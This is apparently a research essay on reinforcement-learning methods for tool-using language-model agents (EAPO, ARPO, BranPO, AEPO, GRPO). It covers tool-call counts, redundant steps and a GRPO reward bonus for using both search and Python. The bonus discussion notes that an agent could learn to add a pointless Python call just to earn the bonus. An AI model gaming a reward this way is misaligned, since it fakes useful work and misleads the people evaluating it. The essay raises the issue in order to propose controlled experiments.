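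On knowledge questions with the 7-billion-parameter model, EAPO averaged 2.08 tool calls and an F1 score of 51.6, while ARPO averaged 2.05 calls and scored 41.2. EAPO also changes how much weight the update gives to confident and uncertain tokens, so its rule for tool use may not account for the whole difference.

BranPO tests whether individual steps are redundant. When a correct trajectory is longer than the average correct one in its group, BranPO goes back to the agent's second-to-last response and samples another continuation. If the new continuation reaches the right answer in fewer steps, BranPO treats the extra step as redundant and ignores it in the update. Recording the share of redundant calls throughout training would show whether a drop in tool calls came from removing unnecessary ones. The test can be wrong, because the agent might have guessed the answer in the shorter attempt.

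Zhao and colleagues added this check because branching can encourage unnecessary searching. When the software cuts a trajectory near its end and the evidence looks incomplete, the agent tends to continue searching. If those continuations succeed, training reinforces checking that the question doesn't need.

Variety can also disappear in the opposite direction, when an agent calls a tool every time, though its queries may still vary widely. Chen and colleagues found that existing methods produced very few training attempts without tools, and they show a trained 3-billion-parameter model that calls tools even for trivial questions.

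ARPO makes trajectories without tool calls even rarer, because every branch contains at least one call. If two of the eight initial trajectories use no tools, adding eight branches reduces their share of the group from 25% to 12.5%. The group then contains more evidence about how to use a tool and proportionally less about whether the agent needs one.

A direct test would give the same questions to several checkpoints from one training run and sample many attempts at each. It would record how often the agent calls a tool, which tool it chooses first, and how many distinct intents its queries express. The results sections of the ARPO and AEPO papers report none of these measures over training. AEPO's cluster counts come closest, but they pool the text of attempts at hundreds of different problems.

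### Fine-tuning and the bonus for using both tools

Agents in these experiments keep using tools partly because of entropy guidance, but also because they were trained on tens of thousands of examples of tool use before reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues describe training their 3-billion-parameter model on three passes through that data in batches of 128, or about 1,280 updates. Reinforcement learning on web research then took only about 310 updates.

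An agent could keep its tool habits through such a short run under many training methods. Training did not penalize drift from the fine-tuned model, so nothing explicitly preserved those habits, but the agent also had little time to lose them. The runs that collapsed in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* lasted thousands of steps.

The 0.1 bonus for correct answers that use both search and Python also encourages tool use. Its effect can be much larger than its size next to a reward of 1 suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

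Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, and four of them used both tools:

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that used both tools | 1.1 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Twelve that used one tool | 1.0 | 0 | −0.58 |

These are the same advantages as in the opening section's perfume example, where one attempt succeeded and three failed. Every attempt succeeded here, but the update pushes the agent towards using both tools as strongly as it pushed the agent towards the successful attempt in that example. The bonus matters much less when half of the attempts fail. If four of the eight correct attempts used both tools, their advantage is +1.09, compared with +0.90 for the other four correct attempts.

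The bonus can therefore preserve tool use on questions the agent has already mastered, where the agent would otherwise learn nothing. It can also teach the agent to add a pointless call. For example, after finding that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, an agent could print the answer in Python and earn the bonus.

The tool-entropy bonus doesn't reward variety between attempts. An agent that makes one search and one Python call in every attempt has a tool entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tools. It would earn the bonus on every correct answer even if all its queries and programs were identical.

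If GRPO, ARPO and AEPO all trained with this reward, the reward alone doesn't explain the differences in their scores. But it makes it hard to attribute their agents' continued use of both tools to entropy. Training GRPO and ARPO with and without the bonus, from the same fine-tuned model, would separate the effect of the bonus from that of entropy. Questions that need only one tool would be the most informative, because an agent that still uses both on them has probably learned to collect the bonus.
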